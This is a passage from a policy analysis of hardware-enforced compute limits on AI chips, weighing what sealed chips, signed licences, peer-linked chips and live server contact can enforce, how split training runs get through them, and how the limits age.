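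The limits would also hurt people who serve large models. A model with 3 trillion weights takes up 6,000 GB, the memory of 75 H100s, so a set of 16 could not run it. Smaller models would fit, and their text output would stay well within the limit on outside communication. Sixteen H100s running Llama 3.1 405B generate about 1,000 tokens a second, which takes 2.1 KB/s, about a seventh of the set's allowance. But a one-megabyte image would take 64 seconds to leave the set, so half a million dollars' worth of chips could send out only about 1,350 images a day.

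Researchers who train small models would have trouble getting their results off the chips. A model of 7 billion weights is far below every threshold, but at 2 bytes per weight it takes up 14 GB, which would need ten days to leave a set of 16 chips. Saving a copy of the weights during training would also take ten days, because a chip cannot distinguish its own server's disk from a machine in another city, and a fault would destroy all work since the last saved copy. A student with a single H100 would wait twelve days to save a 1 GB file.

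Scientific simulation needs large clusters whose chips constantly exchange data. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into columns one kilometre wide and 100 layers high. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so the model has 51 billion cells. If each cell holds 20 numbers of 8 bytes, the model needs about 8,200 GB, the memory of 102 H100s. A set of 16 could hold a square of about 9,000 kilometres on a side. After each time step, the set has to send the cells along the square's edge to its neighbours. That is about 570 MB, which takes ten hours at the permitted speed. With ten-second steps, simulating one day of weather would take ten years. A real program could send less data, but it would have to send thousands of times less to be useful for forecasting.

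A larger set removes some of these refusals. The weather model fits in a set of 128 H100s, so the edges never leave the set. The limit on outgoing data still blocks image services and the small-model researcher. The factory could raise the limit, but only for everyone, including a developer who is splitting a training run.

### What it lets through when sets cooperate

At full use, 200 groups of 16 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year without any group breaking a rule. An ordinary cluster would need the same 3,200 chips, but splitting the run makes training less efficient. Rahman estimated the hardware needed when each group is no faster than 16 H100s and the groups train for up to 740 days over ordinary 100 Mbit/s connections. In those estimates, exceeding 10^24 FLOP takes two groups with hardware worth $1.6 million, exceeding 10^25 takes 34 groups and $31 million, and exceeding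 10^26 takes 4,706 groups, or about 75,000 H100s, at $3.8 billion.

The models are worse than these totals suggest, because each group can hold only a small model, and training a small model on far more text than suits its size wastes much of the computation. After correcting for this, Rahman finds that the $3.8 billion run produces a model about as good as a central run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would. The legal threshold is set in operations, so the run still exceeds it. A regulator who cares mainly about what the model can do would consider the smaller figure a partial success.

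The composite's limit on outgoing data should make splitting much harder than this. Rahman also calculated the hardware cost of a 10^25 run at other connection speeds.

| Outside connection of each group | Groups needed | Hardware cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

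At 10 Mbit/s the chips spend well over 99 per cent of their time waiting, and the composite allows only 125 kbit/s, one-eightieth of that speed. Rahman dismisses bandwidth caps as a countermeasure because no government can stop a determined developer from buying a fast internet connection, but a faster connection cannot get around a limit inside the chip.

The table may overstate the effect, though. Rahman expects low-communication training to stay workable at lower speeds if groups compress their results more and train alone for longer. A compressed update of 2 GB, the size Covenant-72B's participants exchanged, would take 36 hours to leave a set, so a two-year run could have about 500 exchanges. The groups would train alone between exchanges for about a hundred times as long as Covenant-72B's did. Nobody has shown whether copies of a large model that diverge for that long still combine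 into a good one.

Some work certainly gets through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that training compute could shift towards generating synthetic text, leaving weight updates as a small fraction of the total. Text fits under the outgoing limit, so 200 sets could use 10^26 FLOP in a year to write training data for a single model. A developer could also train many separate models and choose the best.

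### What signed messages, peer chips and live contact restore

Signed messages from an authority would correct most of the refusals. They could allow a larger set for the weather service, a higher outgoing limit for an image company, and a frontier run once the developer has filed its reports. The authority could also ration operations through offline licences. If each licence allows 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 172,000 of them, however many chips it runs on.

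The ration can rule out a training run above the threshold only for small owners. Someone who has received fewer than 172,000 licences cannot have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, unless they pooled licences with other buyers. But a company that uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers performs up to 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year, 31 times the threshold, without training anything. The regulator can tell from its licences how much computing it did, but needs other evidence of how much went into one model. Nearly all the companies able to train at the frontier are in this position.

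Peer chips supply part of that evidence. FlexHEG devices keep an encrypted log that lets linked chips add up the operations used to produce the data they hold and stop when the sum reaches the threshold. The fixed set and the outgoing limit are then unnecessary for work that stays on protected chips. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar advantage in encrypted links between accelerators, which could limit the size of a cluster without affecting smaller training runs or the use of finished models.

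The log counts all operations, so its false refusals depend on the threshold. The weather model's 102 chips would need at least 31 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but at full 16-bit speed they could reach 10^24 in under four months.

A server in live contact with the chips can hold the current threshold, a list of stolen keys and a register of each owner's chips, and it can detect when some stop responding. If the regulator also has the log, it has something close to the total that the laws describe, for all work on registered chips. But each chip is then mostly carrying out decisions made elsewhere, and the regulator collects much of the information that local enforcement was meant to keep private.

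| Grade | What the chips can enforce | Runs that still get through | Lawful work still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chip | A ceiling on what one set can do | Any run split among enough sets, at a loss of quality; synthetic text; separately trained models | Reported frontier training, serving the largest models, image services, large simulations |
| Signed messages | A ration per buyer, with exceptions and new limits | Runs by owners whose ordinary use exceeds the threshold, or by buyers who pool licences | Whatever the signer has not yet approved |
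| Peer chips | A running total for linked work | Work on ordinary chips; models that never exchange data | At low thresholds, long simulations; publishing unencrypted weights |
| Live contact | A total per owner under the current rule | Work on unregistered chips | Any work during a long network failure |

The grades differ most in their effect on a large owner. A sealed chip can only prevent that owner from working efficiently, a signer can cut off the supply, and linked chips can calculate a run's total compute if the owner uses no other chips.

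### Ageing

Training methods become three times as efficient each year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today should take a third as much next year. A set of 16 H100s that nobody could use for frontier training when the factory sealed it gets closer every year to being able to train a model that was at the frontier then, with the same chips. The table shows how long such a set would need to train a model as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP in the year of sale.

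| Years after sale | If methods improve threefold a year | If they improve by 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 67 years | 133 years |
| 2 | 22 years | 89 years |
| 3 | 7 years | 59 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 40 years |
| 5 | 10 months | 26 years |

If the current trend continued for five years, one set would be enough. This is a simple extrapolation, and some of the gains may not carry over to 16 old chips, which can train only models that fit in their memory. But even if the final year's figure were off by a factor of three, the run would take two and a half years. The slower column applies if governments also restrain research into better methods, as MIRI's treaty draft intends. A frozen hardware rule therefore holds much better alongside such an agreement, which would need far more than hardware to work.

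Faster chips cause less trouble because the manufacturer can update the numbers for each new generation, but it has to do so. If it kept the limit at 16 chips per set for the accelerators in a GB200 rack, a set would reach 10^24 FLOP in under eleven months instead of two years.

As a chip ages, its frozen rule would permit more dangerous work, but the rule can also become too strict. Ansari notes that the computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, which would be a thousandfold increase over five years. If legislators raise the threshold, chips sealed under the old one will still block work that has become legal. Owners who run ordinary models would also be restricted, because those models will probably have outgrown what a set of 16 chips can hold.

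*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel would base the size of each revision on broad tests of ability, lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less computation than its predecessors. One of CNAS's main arguments for rules on chips is that regulators could change them with a software update. Both proposals require someone to send the chip a signed message.

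### Whether a crude limit is worth having

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for hard limits on the grounds that technical mechanisms can work without a trusted network connection or the cooperation of institutions. Sealing a limit also means nobody can tighten it later or use it to switch off a customer's data centre, which was China's worry about Nvidia's chips. Buyers would still have to trust the manufacturer's choice of limit and the security of its factory, but only once.

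Its supporters can also argue that the composite would raise costs. A developer who could have used one cluster would have to run hundreds of groups inefficiently, and on Rahman's figures even a mild limit on outside traffic multiplies the price. A delay of a year or two might be very valuable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, and a hard limit can be useful without stopping every attempt.

But the burden falls on the wrong people. A company that wants a particular model can buy more sets, accept the inefficiency and finish later. A university whose model is too big for one set cannot link more chips to run it at any price. O'Gara and colleagues say that governance should concentrate on the few frontier developers and leave startups and academics alone, because this is easier and fairer. They also estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced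 in 2023, so rules confined to them would affect few other users of electronics. But a sealed rule cannot distinguish frontier developers from the other users of those chips.

Rahman's ratings of countermeasures support the same conclusion. He rates the burden on uninvolved people as low for a chip registry, very low for whistleblower programmes and extreme for bandwidth caps on internet connections. He also rates the registry as more effective than the caps against states. His comparison does not cover a cap built into AI chips, which would spare ordinary internet users. But it suggests that methods which collect information about owners are more effective and less burdensome. The composite's remaining advantage is that it does not collect this information.

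Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which advocates a global means of pausing AI development, argues that cluster limits are unlikely to last, and recommends them only alongside mechanisms that track total computation. This caution seems right for a limit near 10^24 FLOP, where the composite would stop much lawful work and last a few years at best. A ban at 10^26 FLOP, with sets of several hundred chips and a generous outgoing limit, is easier to justify. It would affect few lawful users other than frontier developers and supercomputing centres, but it would also do less to hinder splitting.

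Neither version exists yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates hardware-enabled restrictions as low in readiness, which it defines as lacking even working prototypes. It rates data-centre controls as high, meaning that they face no technological hurdles.

The manufacturer would also have to decide which chips carry the rule. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought gaming chips in large numbers and linked them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Exempting those chips would leave developers a supply of unrestricted hardware, but restricting them would be hard. A gaming card sends a new picture to a screen many times a second, which it could not do at 1 KB/s, and if the limit did not cover the screen connection, training results could leave through it. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer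 computers unless the computation needed for dangerous AI falls very low. At the current rate of improvement in training methods, an exemption that is safe when a chip is made may become unsafe while the chip is still in use.
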